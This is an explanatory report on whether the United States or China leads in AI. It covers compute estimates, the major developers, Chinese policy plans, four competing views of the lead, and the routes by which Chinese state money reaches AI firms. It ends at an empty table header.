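# Who leads in AI, the United States or China: what is publicly known about Chinese government spending and capability

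## What is being compared, and the terms needed

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments describe AI as a contest. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, compared their official plans in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Washington wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Beijing wants to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". It is hard to tell who is ahead because the Chinese state publishes only part of what it spends, owns and builds, American companies also keep much of their information private, and people who argue about the lead often mean different things by it.

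A country might lead in AI because it has the best model, the most computing hardware or the most money, because more of its people and factories use AI, or because its armed forces do. It can lead on some of these measures and trail on others. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* collects figures from the 2026 AI Index, a yearly Stanford University survey that could be used to argue that either country leads. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing models. American private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though the comparison is somewhat misleading because Chinese state funds also take stakes in companies. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It also holds 74.2% of AI patents, but American patents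 receive more than half of the citations from later patents.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued before a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are running "several different AI races" (Chan, 2026). He said they put more weight on cheap models, wide adoption and robots than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. If only compute and the race to AGI counted, he wrote, the United States would have the decisive advantage. *The Real AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, lists five races: innovation, national security, the economy, the global technology ecosystem and a "race to the bottom". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the same authors, repeats the list. They give the United States a narrow lead in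 innovation but consider its position in the other four much shakier.

The military meaning is the hardest to assess. No public site ranks armies on AI the way Arena ranks chatbots. According to Janes, the defence publisher, China's newest five-year plan prioritises moving the People's Liberation Army (PLA) towards "intelligentised" warfare, centred on AI and autonomous systems.

### Inputs and outputs

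Inputs are what a country puts into AI, such as money, chips, skilled people and electricity. Outputs are the results, chiefly how well models perform when tested and how much people use them. Most people care mainly about outputs, but much of the public argument is about inputs.

One reason is that outputs are easy to hide. Testers need access to a model, so they cannot score one that a company has not released or one inside a military command. Use is almost as hard to see. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), in Time magazine, tried to measure it by revenue. Alibaba is among the few Chinese developers that publish revenue, but its figure, an annualised $22 billion in September 2025, covers its whole cloud division. That figure is an upper limit on what its AI models earn and gives very little indication of the actual amount. Lennart Heim, an AI policy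 researcher, told the magazine that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

Chips and power stations are easier to track, because chipmakers report sales to their shareholders and data centres are large buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Analysts therefore count chips and power stations, then estimate what a country could do with them.

Inputs do not convert into outputs at a fixed rate, and which input is scarce changes over time. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, as Ostrovsky notes, but electricity does little for a developer that cannot get chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Two years later he seems to have needed money as well. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) cites widely shared notes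 of a talk with investors in which he hoped to spend within half a year the money DeepSeek was raising, about 50 billion yuan in a first round with a second of similar size to follow. China also produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, judging by who publishes at a leading conference, but many of them work in America.

### Chips, models and the unit of compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Training sets those numbers by having chips process enormous amounts of text and other data. Running a model, which engineers call "inference", means using the finished numbers to serve people. Both need compute, the computing capacity of specialised chips, and capacity being used for one is unavailable for the other. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025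 about evenly between running models and research, which includes training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. The split matters when comparing countries because a company with a billion users has to use chips to serve them that a company with few users can use to develop its next model.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its specification sheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision (a coarse number format that is precise enough for AI). Another chip's value in H100-equivalents is its own 8-bit peak divided by 1,979 trillion. By the values in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion and so counts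 as about 0.66 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million in January 2026.

The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak speed on paper. Epoch AI itself cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. Chan expects Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth (how fast data reaches the processor). A count in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate how much work chips with slow memory get done.

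The American figures are estimates too, as the count for OpenAI shows. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this most likely means the power drawn by the computing equipment alone, without cooling. It divides that power among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to Nvidia's sales when OpenAI expanded, allowing a few months for installation. Dividing by the watts each chip needs gives a number of chips, which converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which lends the estimate some support.

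The figure for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is less certain. It starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch offers several possible explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but does not choose between them.

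A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capability is at or near the highest in the world at a given date. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one in July 2026. A model can lose this status within months as more capable models appear.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can run and test it on their own machines. The Beijing company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It was the largest open model at the time, according to the Fortune article excerpted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026), and Huxiu puts it at around 3 trillion parameters. Most of the best American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a paid service. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion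 parameters on Hugging Face, the main download site, since the start of 2025, and found fifteen in China and four in the United States. The count covers only published models, so it doesn't show how many organisations in each country have large models.

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China, or to places from which they could reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The Biden administration used these controls in October 2022 and October 2023 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips, especially Nvidia's, and of the machines used to make them.

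### The main companies

Five American developers stand out, and the two largest by revenue own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 give an idea of the developers' size.

| Developer | Where its chips come from | H100-equivalents in use (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company, Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
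| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company, Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | Parent company, SpaceX | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is close to a guess. The owners of the hardware are a slightly different group. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace worldwide at the end of 2025. Anyone comparing American and Chinese compute has to decide whether to count chips by owner or by user.

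The Chinese list starts with three young companies that mostly make models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous abroad in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot makes the Kimi series, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is listed in Hong Kong. They are short of money by American standards. Huxiu put their combined annualised revenue at about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors are still willing to fund them. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, the internet group. DeepSeek and Zhipu are also building data centres of about a gigawatt each, which would make them less like OpenAI, which rents its data centres, and more like Google, which owns them.

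Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business and develops the Qwen models, so it resembles Google or Microsoft more than an AI laboratory. Chan compares its plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, matters most for hardware. It designs the Ascend chips that Chinese developers buy in place of Nvidia's, and expects to make 750,000 of the latest version in 2026. It has also taken the lead in coordinating the Chinese factories and toolmakers that produce them.

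Any list of Chinese developers soon becomes incomplete. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), published in the state-affiliated Global Times, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the start-up MiniMax both released video models on 31 July 2026, the same day as a DeepSeek release. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun building models from scratch.

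### What the Chinese government has said it wants

Foreign accounts of China's AI ambitions rely heavily on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the plan in English. By 2020 Chinese AI should be in step with the most advanced countries, by 2025 some of its technologies should lead the world, and by 2030 China should be the world's "primary AI innovation center". The targets for the size of the core AI industry are 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council admitted in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

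Those yuan figures are targets for how large an industry should become, mostly through the business of private companies. Readers sometimes mistake them for government spending. The State Council named no total for funding. It told officials to make full use of "existing finances" and to let the market play the dominant role.

The next major document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), usually called "AI Plus", is about the use of AI. It directs officials to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The share of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" in use should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The passage gives no denominator for these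 percentages, and 70% of households, of firms or of devices would be very different achievements. The smart devices include phones, cars and wearables, so China could make substantial progress towards the target without having the world's best model. The State Council also called for more "fiscal support" for AI, but again gave no sum.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has the most authority of the three. The national legislature passed it on 12 March 2026. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. According to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, its chapters on computing cover national computing hubs, feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters of AI chips, and state purchases of computing services. They also mention "exploring pathways towards general AI", which is slightly at odds with Chan's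 view that AGI is not the policymakers' goal, though it is only one line in a very long document.

None of the plan's 20 headline indicators covers AI spending. The closest are growth of more than 7% a year in all research and development spending, by companies as well as the state, and a rise in the core digital industries' share of national output from 10.5% to 12.5%. The plan labels both "anticipatory", meaning they are expected results, whereas its targets for carbon emissions and grain capacity are "binding".

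Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the plan. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Chen (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". That seems at odds with Chorzempa's count, but a plan can mention AI often without committing the government to anything. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at a Georgetown University research centre, called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in the DigiChina forum. The plan still deserves attention because, as Jernite and colleagues point out, a new planning law requires central government money to go first to the major tasks and projects that a five-year plan identifies, and requires local governments to draw up their own arrangements to match. The plan therefore helps to predict where public money will go, but figures for the amounts have to come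 from other sources.

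## Four views of who leads

People who study the same public record mostly hold one of four views about who is ahead. Some think the United States has a real lead because compute decides progress and China has little of it. Others think the lead is almost gone. Kyle Chan and others think the two countries are pursuing different goals, and a few analysts doubt that outsiders can tell who is ahead.

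Estimates of how many months China is behind vary, but that is not the main disagreement. President Trump said repeatedly in January 2026 that America was leading "by a lot". Tuquero (2026) rated this half true in a PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, which also cited other estimates. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said three to six months in June 2025, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said six. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match each new best American model in roughly six to 18 months. Rosen (2026) reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing in April that the gap was about seven months.

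These figures overlap, and someone could accept a seven-month lead while holding any of the four views. People disagree more about how much that lead matters, whether it will last, and whether to compare the countries by their best models.

### Compute decides, and China has little of it

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy group, testified at the same hearing as Chan and Mahmood. In the *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he argues that China's main constraint is chips. "It all comes down to compute," he wrote, and that requires many powerful chips with good connections between them. He rules out talent and money as constraints because both countries have talented researchers and plenty of funding. He also rules out data, because frontier models trained on general data routinely beat smaller ones trained on specialised data.

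He also points to efforts to smuggle chips into China. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers there. Smuggling on that scale would show that advanced chips are scarce and valuable in China, but not that they are all that matters.

A better argument for this view comes from a Chinese developer. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, relays what Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek reportedly told investors in May. He said the largest American models already had 800 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each piece of text), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked the compute to train anything bigger. He thought the gaps in talent and applications had the same cause. A laboratory with few chips runs few experiments,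 so it has fewer chances to develop good researchers, and the best ones leave for laboratories with more chips. Its models are then weaker, and so are the products other companies build on them. If Liang is right, the inputs Alperovitch lists are not fully separate, because a shortage of compute eventually causes a shortage of talent.

Liang was talking to investors and wanted money for chips, so he had a reason to blame a shortage of them. But David Feith, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House and is now at the Hudson Institute, notes in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent, which are not short of cash, have also called chips their main constraint. Feith is a little more cautious than Alperovitch. He grants that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a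 government able to mobilise both, and says only that compute is "likely" to be the decisive factor. His main figure is an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

American AI companies make the same case. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips, so its testimony warrants the same caution as Liang's. If Chhabra is right, the United States would lose its lead if China obtained enough compute. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, says in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that three components will determine whether China does: high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging (joining memory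 and processor into one unit) and the logic chips themselves. China is making progress on the first two, and the group thinks Washington has limited direct leverage there.

Alperovitch has another reason to care about a lead of a few months. He expects AI systems to begin meaningfully speeding up their own improvement, a threshold known as recursive self-improvement, and believes the first country to cross it will gain a compounding advantage "that may never be closed". Rhodium Group already sees an early form of this, as frontier laboratories use their models to help develop the next ones. If Alperovitch is right, a seven-month lead could decide the contest. But he offers no evidence that the advantage would be permanent, and a country a few months behind might cross the same threshold a few months later.

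Recent trends are also hard to reconcile with the compute view. Rhodium Group estimates that American firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, yet it says Chinese developers narrowed the capability gap over the same period. If compute decided everything, the gap should have widened. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers were partly using American compute, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, or training on the outputs of American models (distillation). They can also reply that data centres built in 2025 affect the models of 2026 and 2027, in which case the gap would widen later.

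### The lead has almost gone

The main source for the opposite view is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". According to Stanford's slightly more cautious summary, which Rogelberg (2026) quotes in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The argument is that the United States has 23 times as much private investment but only a 2.7% lead in Arena's public voting, so money, and the chips it buys, cannot be what decides the outcome.

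The trend is stronger evidence for this view than the current gap. In May 2023 the best American model was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model on Arena, and by March 2026 the gap was 39 points. Most of that narrowing happened while export controls were in force.

China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*, an article on a Chinese official site, welcomed the Index as marking "the end of a long-assumed US lead in AI". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had gone further in November 2025, when he said China was "going to win the AI race". Hussain (2025), in *Who is winning the global tech race?*, records that he later softened this to "nanoseconds behind America". Neither source is neutral, because Huang wants to sell more chips to China and officials in Beijing welcome claims that export controls have failed. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026),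 which comes from a source with less at stake, reported in August on a Bloomberg analysis in which the American lead was narrowing but the top American systems still tested better.

The headline percentage is less informative than it looks. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters, so dividing 39 points by about 1,500 gives a small percentage whatever the real gap is. Under the chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That margin is narrow, but it reflects the preferences of visitors to a website, many of whom ask questions that both models can answer. The Index cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

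Chinese models seem to have drawn almost level with American ones once and stayed close since. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) goes further, saying that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. But the chart description on the report's web page has American models ahead throughout, and the text puts DeepSeek's R1 five points behind the best American model in February 2025.

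The scores also date from March 2026. By May, Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale, had impressed some people in China enough that they called it a "reverse DeepSeek", according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). Votes on chatbot answers hardly measure that kind of advantage.

### The two countries are running different races

Chan accepts much of what Alperovitch says about compute but disagrees about what China wants from AI. He argues that Chinese policymakers see it as a general-purpose technology, something like electricity, which pays off when factories, hospitals and government offices use it. If so, a model several months behind the best that costs almost nothing might do more for an economy than the best model at a high price. Airbnb, an American company with access to every American model, relies heavily on Alibaba's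 Qwen for its customer service agent because Qwen is fast, capable and inexpensive.

Chan traces the emphasis on low cost to particular engineering choices. Chinese developers rely on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which divide a model into parts and use only some of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computation needed to relate each word to the words before it. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' parameters as heavily rounded numbers, which saves memory, but too much rounding makes the answers worse. American developers use such methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, largely because Chinese developers have fewer chips.

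In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan also argues that both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities influence which race China is running. Rhodium Group broadly agrees but adds that China hasn't abandoned frontier AI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

Rhodium Group uses a broader definition of AI, arguing that the usual focus on chips, models and cloud services "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". It divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to the applications people use, and scores each side from 0 to 4 using market shares. China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The American side dominates chips and cloud computing and has a slight edge in networks. The two are level on models.

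The "American side" in this exercise includes the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the United States alone would score lower in several layers. The tie on models is odd, because Rhodium Group also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. The tie presumably reflects how many people download Chinese models, which is reasonable to measure but different from capability.

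Many prominent Americans share some version of this view. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among them Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michael Froman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations and wonders whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". In Time, Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI* (2026) similarly argues that China's bet on scale, speed and real-world adoption may prove decisive.

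There are two good reasons to doubt this view. First, CSIS finds it unclear that China is ahead even in adoption, because surveys contradict one another. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, but Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Second, Mythos made relying on "good enough" models look riskier. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called the result "one-way transparency", in which Americans with Mythos can find the holes in Chinese software, but China cannot find and fix them all until it has a comparable model. Being a few months behind may do serious harm to a country defending its power grid, even if it matters little to a company that wants a customer service agent.

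### Public evidence cannot settle it

Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at the American firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that China operates models that are not public. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent work under close government oversight, so outsiders know little about what else they may have built. He said the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

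A report from JPMorganChase's centre for geopolitics gives a more general reason, which is that neither the two governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties. The true position therefore tends to stay hidden until an event reveals it, as the release of R1 did in January 2025. Rhodium Group has a narrower concern, that it will remain hard to say how much of China's progress is its own unless someone can see which Chinese companies rent American chips and which distil American models.

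Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025, which Feith cites, is uncertain by more than a factor of five, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Perez gives a reason to think that hidden models exist, but no evidence that they are better than the public ones. American companies have unreleased models too. The public got Fable 5, a version of Mythos with heavy safety restrictions, rather than Mythos itself. The American lead could therefore be wider than public models suggest as easily as it could be narrower.

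Chips also limit what a hidden programme could achieve. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total of around two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. A secret laboratory would have to draw on that total and compete for chips with every Chinese company that has customers to serve. This argument fails if the estimate misses many chips, but someone who believes in a large secret programme should be able to say roughly where its chips came from.

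### Which views fit together

The compute view and the different-races view can both be accurate. Chan concedes that the United States would win a race on compute alone, and JPMorganChase combines the two views, saying America has a "meaningful overall lead" that is fragile where China is gaining. The two views disagree about priorities. Alperovitch thinks that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century, which implies that a lead in robots would do little to make up for falling behind in those areas.

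Near-parity in models fits even better with the view that the two countries are running different races. Stanford HAI expects that as models become harder to tell apart, competition will shift to cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Chinese developers have put much of their effort into lowering costs.

The main disagreement is between the compute view and the claim that the lead has almost gone. Both can be true now if Chinese developers are keeping up with the help of American chips and models, but they imply different futures. If compute decides progress, the gap should widen again once that help stops or American spending takes effect, but it should stay small if clever engineering can make up for missing chips.

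Doubt about the evidence is compatible with all three views. It is a reason to hold them less confidently, but it doesn't show in which direction they are wrong.

### The questions that divide them

How much the Chinese state spends matters most to the claim that China caught up cheaply. The private investment figure excludes guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies. Stanford HAI estimates that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. If public money brings China's total close to America's, the Arena scores would still be valid, but they would no longer be evidence that China caught up cheaply. A large total would also give Alperovitch's view some support, since a country that spends heavily and still trails probably lacks something money can't easily buy. A small total would favour those who credit Chinese efficiency. Where the money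 goes also matters. Chan notes that robots and other machines guided by AI are a key target of a new $138 billion national guidance fund. If most state money goes to such things, that would be good evidence that Beijing is running a different race.

The views also depend on how much compute China can use, meaning chips it owns, has smuggled in or can rent abroad. Alperovitch's view is strongest if China has few chips and its models fall behind. If its models keep pace with few chips, compute matters less than he thinks. If China has many chips, compute might still decide progress, but China would have more of it than he supposes. If careful counts continue to differ by a factor of five, Perez has the stronger argument, at least for now.

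The past effect of chip controls is hard to judge because so much else changed at the same time. Feith thinks they are working, since Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. Chan thinks they have slowed China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later. Washington is considering limits on remote access and penalties for distillation, which Rhodium Group points out would test how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. The compute view would be much stronger if Chinese models slipped back within a year or so of effective enforcement, and hard to defend if they didn't. A surge in competitive Chinese chips would support Chan's view, though Feith could answer that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls.

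The direction of the capability gap is more telling than its size. Alperovitch should expect the gap to grow through 2026 and 2027, as the data centres from the year America outspent China ten to one come into use. If the gap instead shrinks to a month or two on hard tests, and not only in popularity votes, that would favour the view that the lead has almost gone. Measuring the gap in months can mislead, because when progress speeds up, a constant delay of seven months covers a larger difference in ability.

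Evidence of hidden capability will probably emerge by accident. If a Chinese company or ministry revealed a model well ahead of anything China had released, that would support Perez's caution, and most published estimates would need revising. Signs that the state relies on the same models as everybody else would count against a large secret lead. One small sign is that DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its military healthcare, according to a Foundation for Defense of Democracies finding reported by The Cipher Brief. But an army could easily use public models for healthcare and secret ones for weapons.

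What counts as leading is partly a matter of values, so facts can narrow the argument but not settle it completely. If cheap models clearly raised productivity in Chinese industry, and by more than expensive models do in American firms, that would support Chan and Rhodium Group. Signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and that the leader is pulling away as a result, would support Alperovitch. The military value of a short lead depends on the kind of conflict. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But a model like Mythos can find flaws in an opponent's software as soon as it is ready, so a few months might be enough in that kind of conflict.

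## How state money reaches Chinese AI and which parts are published

China's government publishes many figures on AI but no total for its own spending, which is needed to judge whether the country caught up cheaply. In October 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, counted over 6,600 AI companies and gave a figure for national computing power, according to *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026) from 央广网, China's national radio broadcaster. The only government money the ministry mentioned was a 60 billion yuan investment fund, about $9 billion at the time's rate of roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

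Public money reaches civilian AI through at least seven routes: the science and technology budget, two large grant programmes, guidance funds, local subsidies, state-owned companies and state banks. Outsiders can see some of these fairly well and others hardly at all.

### Research budgets and grants

The Ministry of Finance reports what central and local governments spend on science and technology. The 2025 budget was 1.24 trillion yuan, 95.9 billion more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The final accounts give more detail. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, examined the 2018 accounts, which the ministry released the following July. Those accounts divide research money into basic research (64.9 billion yuan), applied research (175.7 billion) and technical development (196 billion), with no line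 for AI. Another 308.8 billion yuan, 37% of all science and technology spending that year, appears under no heading, and some of it is probably military. The state pays for most basic AI research in China, as Luong (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Ngor Luong Testimony*, but the accounts list that money on the same line as funding for physics and medicine.

Grant programmes are the best-documented channel for state funding. The National Natural Science Foundation, which spends central government money, is the country's largest funder of basic research. For 2018, outsiders could search the titles, abstracts and values of its individual grants. Acharya and Arnold found 1,268 that used AI terms, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the total value. The foundation's own figures for its main programme, available within months of the year's end, put the share at 1.2% for "AI" and 3.2% with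 "automation" included, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI.

The National Key R&D Programmes, also funded from the central budget, pay for more applied work. The government invites proposals through public calls, which give a sum for each programme but not for the projects inside it. Acharya and Arnold read 40 calls covering 594 projects and counted 22 of the projects as AI by a strict standard, or 85 by a generous one. To estimate spending, they had to assume that every project in a programme got an equal share. The calls also show only planned spending. After 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology stopped publishing what it actually awarded and to whom, according to *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a 2024 study by Brussee and von Carnap for the Berlin research institute MERICS.

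### Guidance funds

A central or local government sets up a guidance fund by putting in some capital and asking state companies and private investors for more. The government's share comes from tax revenue and land sales, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. News reports usually cover the launch and give the fund's announced size, and the company registry then shows its partners and registered capital. The money is harder to trace after that, because funds seldom publish a full list of what they own.

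On 19 October 2026 a ministry official told reporters that the 60 billion yuan AI fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but he didn't name them or say how much they had received, according to 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an article on the portal Sina. The article used registry entries and press reports to identify about 16 investments, though the count is approximate because the article is a repost from a trade account. The payments with a known value came to around 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund, 21 months after its launch. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), from the business publication Caixin, lists only three disclosed direct investments. The rest of the money may be unspent, or the fund may have spent some of it on investments that haven't been made public.

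A fund's size can mean four things: the target it announces, the capital its partners commit, the capital they pay in, or the sum that reaches companies. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that 2,023 guidance funds, excluding infrastructure partnerships, had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 and commitments of 6.44 trillion, or 62% of the target. These funds cover every favoured industry, not only AI. Paid-in capital can be much lower than the target. The China Internet Investment Fund, founded in 2017, planned for 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion.

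Another error is to count the AI fund's full 60 billion yuan as spending in its launch year. The fund has a life of 13 years, so at an even pace it would spend about 4.6 billion yuan a year, and the launch-year figure would be thirteen times too high.

Money from a guidance fund also differs from a grant because the state may get it back. The China Internet Investment Fund has taken 36 companies public, including the robot maker Unitree. Wang adds that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause. This clause makes a stake work partly as a loan, because the company must buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date.

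### Local subsidies, state companies and banks

Cities and provinces offer their own grants, cheap premises and computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented compute. Each government announces its schemes separately, and a scheme's ceiling may be far above what it pays out. Calculating the total paid would mean collecting payment records from hundreds of local authorities.

Spending by state-owned companies is much easier to track. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres on a large scale, and as listed companies they publish accounts and tell investors what they plan to spend. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* uses this guidance, along with guidance from private companies, to project 932 billion yuan of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. That total includes spending by private companies such as Alibaba, so it is not a measure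 of government spending.

It is debatable whether even the telecoms' share counts as state money, because the state controls these companies but their customers' phone bills pay for much of what they do. China Mobile also runs a 26 billion yuan investment fund. According to the Sina article, about 43 of the fund's 58 holdings are in AI, quantum technology or robotics. One of them, a quantum computing company, was already selling to China Mobile's cloud business when the fund invested. A state group can be both a start-up's shareholder and its customer, and a tally of investments leaves out what it spends as a customer.

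Banks may matter more than their small place in the debate suggests. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI firms depend heavily on share sales and bank loans and, unlike American ones, have not yet turned to bonds. Bank loans are private contracts and don't require the prospectus that a company must issue when it sells bonds to the public. The central bank reports that outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology companies reached 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21.2% in a year, but that figure has no AI category. Because borrowers have to repay the loans, the subsidy is only what they save compared with a commercial rate, and no official series measures that.

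### One yuan, counted four times

Even if every channel published full accounts, adding them together would count some money more than once, because public bodies pass it to one another. The national venture capital guidance fund, launched in 2025 with 100 billion yuan, has three tiers. The national fund invests in three regional funds, each covering several provinces or cities. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, typically run by private managers, which choose the start-ups. The same yuan from the finance ministry could therefore appear in the accounts of all three tiers.

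| Where the yuan goes | The figure that becomes public | Sum of the figures so far |
|---|---|---|
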